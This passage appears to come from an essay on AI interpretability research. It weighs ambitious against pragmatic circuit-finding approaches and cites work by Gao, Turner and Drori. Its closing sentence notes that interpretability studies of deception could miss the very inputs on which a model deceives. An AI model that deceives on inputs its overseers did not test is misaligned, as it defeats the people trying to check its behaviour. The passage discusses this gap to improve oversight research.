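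Researchers disagree partly about whether a short description exists at all. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the ambitious approach however much compute researchers had. The millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model are some evidence for this. Defenders of the ambitious approach can reply that Turner and colleagues counted those weights in one particular set of units, and that a network can look dense in one set and sparse in another. This reply is reasonable but hard to test, because failing to find better units doesn't prove that none exist.

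The pragmatic approach, which explains only the behaviour that matters, has a different weakness: researchers must know in advance which inputs involve that behaviour. Drori searched for circuits using prompts with two people of different genders. Many of the circuits were small, readable and accurate on those prompts, but the prompts could not have revealed that the circuits would fail when the genders matched. Similarly, researchers explaining how a model handles deception might leave out the inputs on which it deceives.
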